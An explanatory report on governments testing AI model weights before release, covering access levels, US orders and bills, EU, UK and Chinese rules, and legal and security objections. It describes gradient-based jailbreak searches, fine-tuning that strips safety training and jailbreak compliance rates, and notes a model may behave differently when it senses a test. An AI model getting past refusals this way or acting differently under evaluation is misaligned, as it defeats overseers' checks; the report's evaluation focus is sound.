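# Government Testing of AI Model Weights Before Deployment Approval

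## What it means to test a submitted model before release

Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed experiments on it and approved the sale. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating advanced AI this way, based on how US agencies approve new aircraft types and medicines. In one strict version for AI, the developer gives the regulator the model itself. The regulator runs its own tests, compares the results with the developer's claims, and only then allows or forbids release.

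Governments already test unreleased models. By May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet public. Most of this testing is done by agreement with developers, and The Next Web reported that CAISI has no power to block a release.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, which developers call weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next word of a text and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the right word more likely. The weights stay fixed after training.

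To run the model, a computer cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and a user never sees them. The final layer produces a score for every possible next token. The computer converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

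Larkfield, a fictional company, has a new model with one trillion weights. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes. Larkfield may release the model only if the model complies with fewer than 1% of a defined class of dangerous requests.

How Larkfield's model behaves will depend on how someone runs it as well as on its weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt format that the developer supplies. CAISI also had two versions of the weights to choose from, one at 2 bytes per number and one rounded to 1 byte. It tested the rounded version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its own users.

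There are many more such settings. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, lists the permitted length of the text, the amount of reasoning before an answer, the randomness in picking tokens, and whether safety filters are on. Even with randomness set to zero, answers can vary with how a server groups requests. So Larkfield's submission must include a manifest, a signed list of everything that makes up the system: weights, code, instructions, tools, filters and settings.

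Testers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. One that CAISI used on GLM-5.2 has 30 requests for help with hacking, each worded so that the malicious purpose is plain. AI graders judge each answer, and the result is the share that fully comply. Checking Larkfield's requirement takes the same kind of measure but many more requests, because one compliant answer out of 30 is already 3.3%.

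Results on such tests differ widely between models. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets around refusals. The figure for US reference models was 8%. Larkfield would fail even at 8% if the regulator counts jailbroken answers. Someone has to decide before the test begins whether those answers count.

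### What a copy of the weights adds

Outside testers have mostly had black-box access, which means they send inputs and read outputs, much as a user does in a chat window. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, uses an outside regulator as its standard example of someone with only black-box access.

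A tester with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and activations, and can retrain the model. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but researchers disagree about where it ends and white-box access begins. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts any retraining as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts retraining on the tester's own data as grey-box, and access as white-box only if the tester can also change the training objective.

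Black-box testing can show that a model has a failure by finding an input that makes it misbehave. But as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of tests can show that a model has no failures unless testers add assumptions about the inputs they didn't try. If Larkfield's model refuses 10,000 dangerous requests in a row, that is good evidence that it will refuse similar requests, but poor evidence that no odd string of characters would switch the refusals off.

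White-box access doesn't remove this problem, but it gives the tester much better ways to search. A tester who has the weights can calculate how a small change in each part of the input would shift the output, and use the results to find an input that gets past the model's refusal. Text comes in whole tokens, which can't change by a small amount, so in practice the tester uses the calculation to choose replacement tokens and then tries them. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, and a person typing into a chat window would almost never find them. A black-box tester can build an attack on an open model and then use it on the model under test, though it will be less precisely tailored than one built with that model's own weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models.

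When a model declines to explain something dangerous, a tester can retrain a copy to find out whether the model is unable to explain it or has only been trained to refuse. Safety training often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo the safety training almost entirely. If the retrained copy complied, Larkfield would not be in breach, since the 1% rule concerns the model as released. But the regulator would learn what a thief could do with stolen weights or a customer could do with a retraining service.

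A tester can also read the model's activations. A common method is to train a small classifier to detect from them whether the model is representing a particular thing. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model might flatter users according to their politics. A black-box tester can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not do this. They concede that these methods are imperfect, and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis of a model's internal workings to large models.

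Holding a copy of the model also makes the tester more independent of the developer. The tester chooses the machines and settings, can repeat a test next month on the same file, and doesn't show the developer the questions. Two government tests from July 2026 illustrate the difference. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reported nine capability benchmarks plus tests of safeguards and security. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute of another Chinese model, whose weights were not yet public. The way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wider margin of error.

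Testers can get some of these advantages without a copy of the weights. Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed, and a developer could let testers run any computation on the developer's machines while blocking them from copying the weights.

There is also a case for testing the model through its chat window. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because a system's outputs are direct evidence of how it behaves in practice. This seems right, and it is a reason not to test the bare weights alone. If Larkfield will sell its model behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a test without the filter examines a version that no customer will use. The regulator therefore needs the complete system to judge the product, as well as the weights to search hard for failures.

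### How this differs from other kinds of oversight

A developer that evaluates its own model picks the questions and settings and decides which results to publish, even if it uses the same benchmarks as government testers. Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, no benchmark results for cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

An audit of a company's management is different from a test of its model. Auditors check who can access the weights, how well the company protects them, and whether staff follow its announced safety plan. How well a company is run does not determine whether its model passes the 1% rule.

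Approval based on paperwork is the easiest to confuse with testing, since both end in a licence. *Certified Safe* recounts how American medicine came to require this kind of approval. In 1937 a drug company's laboratory cleared a new liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was toxic. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. That was a large step, but the regulator still judged evidence that the firm had produced, whereas a regulator that tests submitted weights produces the evidence itself. The scheme in *Certified Safe* falls somewhere between, because the regulator lists the requirements and the developer plans the experiments meant to show that the model meets them.

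### The procedure in symbols

S(w; x) is the score of a model with weights w on a set of test data x, with higher scores better. The notation follows *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to design an auction that rewards compliance.

1. The developer submits w and reports the score s_dev = S(w; x_dev), which it measured on its own data.
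2. The regulator computes s_reg = S(w; x_reg) on data of its own.
3. The regulator approves the release if s_reg ≥ ε, where ε is the pass mark, and bars it otherwise.

For Larkfield, S is the share of dangerous requests that the model does not comply with, and the pass mark is just above 0.99. On a test of 1,000 requests, a model can comply with at most nine and still pass.

The regulator uses the developer's score only as a check, not in the third step. Bornstein and colleagues assume that both sets of data are independent draws from the same source, so the two scores estimate the same quantity and differ only by chance. If the model's true rate of compliance is 0.8%, then 5 compliances in Larkfield's thousand requests and 11 in the regulator's would not be surprising, although 11 is still a fail. Sixty in the regulator's thousand would be very surprising, and there are several possible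 explanations. The regulator might have the settings wrong, or Larkfield might have submitted a different file, trained the model on its own test questions, or left out the kind of request on which the model does badly.

Bornstein and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that developers and regulators tend to rely on the same well-known data sets. This may not reassure a regulator, because a developer can train on questions that are available to everyone. NIST (2026) has started a voluntary programme to address this concern, in which developers submit models and the institute tests them on data it keeps private.

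The two scores can also differ on real models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software benchmark. The gap may come from familiarity with public tests or from differences in what the two sets of tasks require.

### What the regulator must establish

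Computing s_reg is the easy part, but a pass shows that the product on sale meets the requirement only if the regulator also establishes three other things.

The regulator must make sure that the submitted model is the one Larkfield means to sell, because nothing in a 2-terabyte file identifies it as such and Larkfield could send a related but tamer model. A mistake in the set-up would also spoil the test. The regulator first addresses this at the handover, when it records a hash of the files (a short digital fingerprint that changes if any bit changes) and takes the signed manifest. It does so again when it checks the self-report, by rerunning the developer's tests on the submitted weights. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, reproducing the developer's results on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark to rule out configuration errors. NAAIMES recommends the same comparison. The comparison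 is better at catching mistakes than deliberate substitution, since a related model might well earn the same scores.

A model could pass a test made of chat questions and still help build attacks when it works as an agent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks of building a working attack on software step by step. The regulator addresses this problem mainly when it designs the test and decides which requests count and how many it needs. Two later steps are also relevant: elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do, and the search for gaming by the developer or the model. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

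The approved model must be the one that people later use. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change substantially during the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, so the released version may differ from the tested one. Changes continue after release, when Larkfield updates the weights, rewrites the standing instructions or loosens a filter. The hash from the handover shows whether two files are identical, but not which file is answering customers' questions in a data centre. To establish that, the regulator needs to continue checks after approval on the machines that serve the public.

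## Who can require a developer to submit a model

No US law in force requires Larkfield to give its model to a federal agency for testing before release. CAISI tests the models that developers choose to share with it. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to make a developer withdraw two models. Several bills in Congress would make testing compulsory, though they differ on who should run the tests.

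Most of these laws and proposals refer to "access" to a model, which could mean a copy of the weights, a connection to the developer's servers or a visit to its offices. If a law doesn't say which, a developer can argue that access through a chat window is enough.

### Agreements with CAISI

CAISI signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

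The agreements let the government test models before and after public release. According to CAISI, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. CAISI's announcement doesn't mention weights. It describes the purpose as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a bad result can fix the model or release it anyway. Developers without an agreement have no obligations to CAISI.

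CAISI needed no agreement to download and test GLM-5.2, but the model had already been released, so it was too late to stop the release. A legal power to demand weights matters most for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a second voluntary route. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then do three things if they wish:

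1. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
3. They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If Larkfield plans to give its model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March, the government's access would start on 30 January at the earliest. The order sets no interval between the two releases, so the public release could come a day or months later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry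 had wanted 14.

The order covers only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at explaining how to culture a pathogen would fall outside it. The order doesn't mention weights. It requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders, but leaves the form of access to a framework that the agencies had 60 days to design. They finished the framework in August and have not published it. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose its contents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether participating developers hand over weights or only give access through an interface.

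The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. On paper, Larkfield could therefore release its model without taking part in the arrangement.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, covers both events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and regards the result as licensing in practice.

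This may not legally contradict the order, although it appears to, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises. A later section preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and to foreign nationals inside the United States.

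Export control is a poor substitute for a testing law. It has no safety standard that a model must pass and no procedure for submitting weights, so a developer can't know in advance what would satisfy the government. Challenging a decision is also hard because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statutory rules on public notice and court review, although a developer can still bring a constitutional claim.

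The withdrawal does put pressure on developers to agree to voluntary requests, and they may well cooperate more as a result. When officials ask Larkfield for early access, its lawyers will remember that the same government took a competitor's best products off the market for 19 days. But the government's leverage depends on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, and on officials' willingness to use it again.

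### Outside auditors by 31 December

In a third White House arrangement, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that involves no submission to the government. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding and reports that the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on its first deadlines on 3 December.

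By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) puts the deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and no reported term of the accord makes a release depend on the auditors' findings.

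### Bills that would make testing compulsory

In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". CAISI's 40-odd evaluations show that companies will allow a good deal of testing. But a developer has the most reason to withhold a model when it expects the model to do badly, so agreements it can leave are least reliable in that case.

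The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the oldest of the main proposals and comes closest to requiring developers to submit weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to supply the materials the department requests, which the bill says can include model weights, code, training data and architecture details. A summary by the security company ObjectSecurity puts the penalty for violations at $1 million or more a day.

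The bill bars deployment unless the developer complies with the programme, which requires taking part and handing over what the department asks for, but not reaching a pass mark. If Larkfield supplied everything and its model then fulfilled 5% of dangerous requests, the ban on deployment would apparently not apply. Approval would come later, if at all. According to the text on congress.wiki, the department would use the test results to draw up a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements.

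Three newer proposals would let the government stop a model's release. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the testing.

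The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and have since circulated a discussion draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost at once.

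The SAFE AI Act is closer than the MONITOR Act to the procedure in the opening section, because the government would produce the evidence itself. The testers would go to the model, though, so the weights might never leave the developer's machines. The MONITOR Act sets the stricter condition for release. Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator holds up the developer. If the government can only block models, a slow regulator may let a dangerous one through.

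The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, exists in two versions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put his name to the July 2026 text. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with outside verifiers and a power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards.

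The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), details how verification by private bodies might work. It places its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These developers must each hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation assesses whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, and reports to the department and the developer at least every six months. The bill defines risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The assessment is mostly an audit of management, although the organisation may also ask for access to the company's systems.

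The July text defines "model weight" but uses the term mainly for security. For example, a developer must report theft of weights as an incident within 72 hours. The access clause for verifiers covers "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the assessment. That could include weights, but Larkfield could argue that a copy isn't reasonably necessary if the verifier can run its tests on Larkfield's own servers. The developer may also impose narrowly tailored security rules on verifiers. The bill's best protection against stonewalling is that the verifier's report must describe any material limit on access.

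Separate Senate negotiations have involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests, and had published no text by mid-September.

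Opinion in Congress has moved quickly. In June a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, offered only a voluntary federal testing programme. It would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By December the leading proposals had dropped both ideas. None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

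### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU can already require developers to let it evaluate their models. Article 92 of its AI Act (2024) gives this power to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and covers any general-purpose model. The office can use the power when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

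To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access to it "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The article mentions source code but not weights, although source code is of little use without them, so a request for weights would have to fall under "further appropriate technical means". The article requires the Commission to set out the details in implementing rules. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

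The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable. It does not approve models before release. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Larkfield could therefore launch in Europe without seeking approval, but would have to give the AI Office access to the model if the office later requested it.

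Britain relies on developers' consent, as the US does. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department and tests models under voluntary agreements. It can't compel a company to submit a model, and it can't stop a release.

China comes closest to routinely making approval depend on a test. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The company first tests its own model. A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which reviewers draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

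Officials then question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. As in the opening section, the regulator runs its own test before launch, but this one is black-box and much of it concerns censorship. It shows that a government can test a large number of models this way. It is weaker evidence that a government could detect a rare and dangerous ability, which is harder to test for than whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers.

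### What American states require instead

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus for requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The laws of California, New York and Illinois take this approach, but none requires a developer to submit its model for government testing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but have only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from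 2028.

Larkfield could face a fine under these laws if it broke its published framework. But a $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it would come after the model was already in use.

### Objections in law

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A general testing requirement based on export control law would be open to challenge on that ground.

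President Biden's order of October 2023 had a similar weakness. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results and who held the weights, but it didn't require them to submit the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The obvious remedy is a statute, which would supply the missing authority and remain in force after a change of president. Developers could still raise several constitutional objections to a statute.

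Model weights are extremely valuable trade secrets because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's secret test data could be property. But it found no taking where the company had submitted the data to register a product, knowing how the agency might use and disclose the data. The outcome could differ for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. By this reasoning, Congress could make submission a condition of release if the law stated in advance who would see the weights and the government followed it.

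Developers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) in response, which concerned a scheme that made growers hand over part of their raisin crop. The Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. It said the pesticide case was different because that case concerned hazardous products and information about their hazards. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether judges see a frontier model as a hazardous product, like a pesticide, or as an ordinary one, like raisins. Congress could make the law easier to defend by limiting it to models with a demonstrated dangerous ability.

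Compensation would do little to make up for Larkfield's loss if its weights leaked. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets commit a crime, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights, so securing them is a serious practical problem. Testing on the developer's premises, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, reduces this risk but gives the government less independence than holding a copy would.

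A second objection concerns searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. A law that let the government demand weights would need to give developers a similar chance for review, which could be quick. This requirement affects how Congress drafts the law more than whether it can pass one.

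Free speech raises the hardest questions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a social media company against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Developers could make the same free speech argument against a duty to publish opinions about their models' risks. The argument is much weaker against a duty to submit a model confidentially, because the developer would be sending a file of numbers to a regulator and communicating nothing to the public.

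Blocking a release is more open to legal challenge, because American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption code was such a rule, although the court later withdrew the opinion. A researcher who wants to post weights online for others to study could make the same argument with some force. A company selling access to a running model would have a weaker case, because the government would be regulating what a service does for its customers.

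A statute would probably survive most of these challenges if it made release depend on confidential testing, set a published standard, and gave developers prompt access to a court. The government's current method, which relies on voluntary access while export controls remain available, has a weaker legal basis.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | What the developer provides | To whom, and when | Can the government stop release? |
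|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024, 2026), voluntary | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Access to models, often with safeguards reduced | CAISI, before and after release | No |
| Order of 2 June 2026, voluntary | Developers of models with advanced cyber abilities | Access, in a form that is not public | Federal government, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not under the order |
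| Export controls, in force | Anthropic, in June 2026 | No submission procedure | Commerce Department | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| White House accord (September 2026), nonbinding | Six signatory companies | No submission to government | Outside auditors, hired by 31 December | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, bill | Developers using more than 10^26 training operations | Weights, code and data on request | Energy Department, before deployment | Only if the developer does not take part |
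| MONITOR Act, bill | Developers of advanced models | Model for outside evaluation | Independent verifiers, before release | Yes, release needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised bill | Developers of advanced models | Model and safety practices for outside evaluation | Independent verifiers | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Access for evaluators inside the company | Government evaluators, before internal or public use | Yes |
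| EU AI Act, Article 92, in force | Providers of general-purpose models | Access by API or other technical means, including source code | AI Office, on request | No prior approval, but it can seek restriction or withdrawal |
| UK arrangement, voluntary | Developers that agree | Access to models | AI Security Institute, often before release | No |
| Chinese filing rules, in force | Public services that can influence opinion | Self-assessment, and a model that officials can question | Cyberspace Administration, before launch | Yes |
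| California SB 53, in force | Large frontier developers | Published framework, incident reports | Public and state officials, incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports | Public and state officials, incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | Outside auditors, from 2028 | No |

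## Giving the tester access to the weights

A legal right of access doesn't settle whose machines will run the model. Larkfield could send the regulator a copy of the weights, invite the regulator's testers to its own premises, or let them work remotely through an interface that permits more than a chat window does. The two sides could also use sealed hardware, meaning a processor that runs a program in isolation so that the machine's operator can't read or alter that program.

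Larkfield wants to protect its weights from thieves and competitors, and the regulator wants to hide its test questions from Larkfield, which could otherwise train the model to do well on them.

| Arrangement | Possible tests | What could leak | Main cost | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on government machines | All, at any time | Weights, from a second site | A secure data centre and skilled staff | The developer trusts the government to guard the file |
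| Developer's premises | All that the developer's rules allow | Questions, and the developer's methods | Travel, vetting and supervision | The regulator trusts the developer's machines |
| Remote access with extra permissions | Those that the interface supports | Questions, and use of the model through stolen logins | Building the interface | The regulator trusts the developer to run the right model |
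| Sealed hardware | Those that testers can program in advance | Weights or questions, if someone breaks the hardware | Specialised software and some speed | Both trust the chip makers and whoever guards the building |

### Moving and running two terabytes

Sending Larkfield's two terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. Guarding the file afterwards and running the model correctly are much harder.

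To run the model, the regulator has to fit the weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Twenty-five GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each would hold only the weights. The model also needs memory for its activations and the text it is processing, so four servers with eight GPUs each would be a more realistic minimum. The GPUs exchange data constantly while the model runs, and the regulator will probably need the developer's own software to coordinate them.

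Retraining is harder still. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often spend weeks or months choosing the code and settings for it, so a tester who starts from scratch loses a lot of time.

Simple tests are cheap once the model is running. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, estimates a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a leading model of that time. At that price, a thousand requests with thousand-token answers would cost about $5. Long agent tasks cost far more, but the building and staff would probably still be the larger expense.

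Besides the weights, the submission has to contain everything else on the manifest and some extras for the testers:

- The code that runs the model, including its architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fill in.
- The settings and the standing instructions.
- The tools that the model can use, and the program that lets it work as an agent. Charnock and colleagues note that this program can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same.
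- The filters on inputs and outputs, as separate parts that the tester can switch off. Otherwise the tester may not be able to tell a refusal by the model from a block by a filter.
- A version with safeguards reduced, which developers call "helpful-only" because they leave out the training that teaches the model to refuse.
- The code and settings for retraining.

The helpful-only version shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, so it is especially useful both to testers and to anyone who steals it. The regulator shouldn't assume that this version is as capable as the product. With white-box access to the product, the regulator can retrain it to remove the refusals and compare the result with the helpful-only version.

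### What white-box tests require

When Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access in January 2024, some companies had already lobbied to limit what outside testers could see. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Testers with access to the weights can alter a model's activations while it runs, instead of searching for a text that would produce the same effect. Activations, unlike tokens, can be changed by small amounts, which makes it easier to find a change that works. If Larkfield's model still refused dangerous requests under this treatment, it would probably withstand many text attacks too. The evidence for that inference comes mostly from models that process images.

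A regulator doesn't need to hold a copy of the weights to run white-box tests. Casper and colleagues compare the techniques that each level of access allows, and find that a tester who can run any computation on the model through the developer's interface, but can't copy the weights, could use every white-box technique on their list. They call this "de facto white-box" access, but acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

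The main argument for giving the tester a copy of the weights is independence from the developer, who then can't end the test early. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. With three weeks or less, testers usually have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access when the decision to release depends on the results, as it always does under approval regulation.

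### The security case against a copy

Stolen weights are valuable because a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. The developer cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used or switch it off. RAND counted at least one and perhaps two permanent leaks of leading models, which came from Meta and Mistral.

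*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast for models trained on personal data. Anyone who receives the weights can copy and examine them without limit, and the provider can't take them back. A provider that only answers queries can withdraw the service at any time, although people keep the answers they already have.

Giving the government a copy of the weights creates a second place from which they could be stolen. RAND's report covers 38 ways to attack weights and sets out five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states with greater resources.

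Giving the tester a copy of the weights adds to the existing risk of theft, because the company still has its own copy. This is true even if a classified government facility would be harder to break into than a company's data centre, as supporters of a copy could reasonably argue. Government secrets also leak. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. A facility that held the weights of every leading developer would be a more attractive target than any single company.

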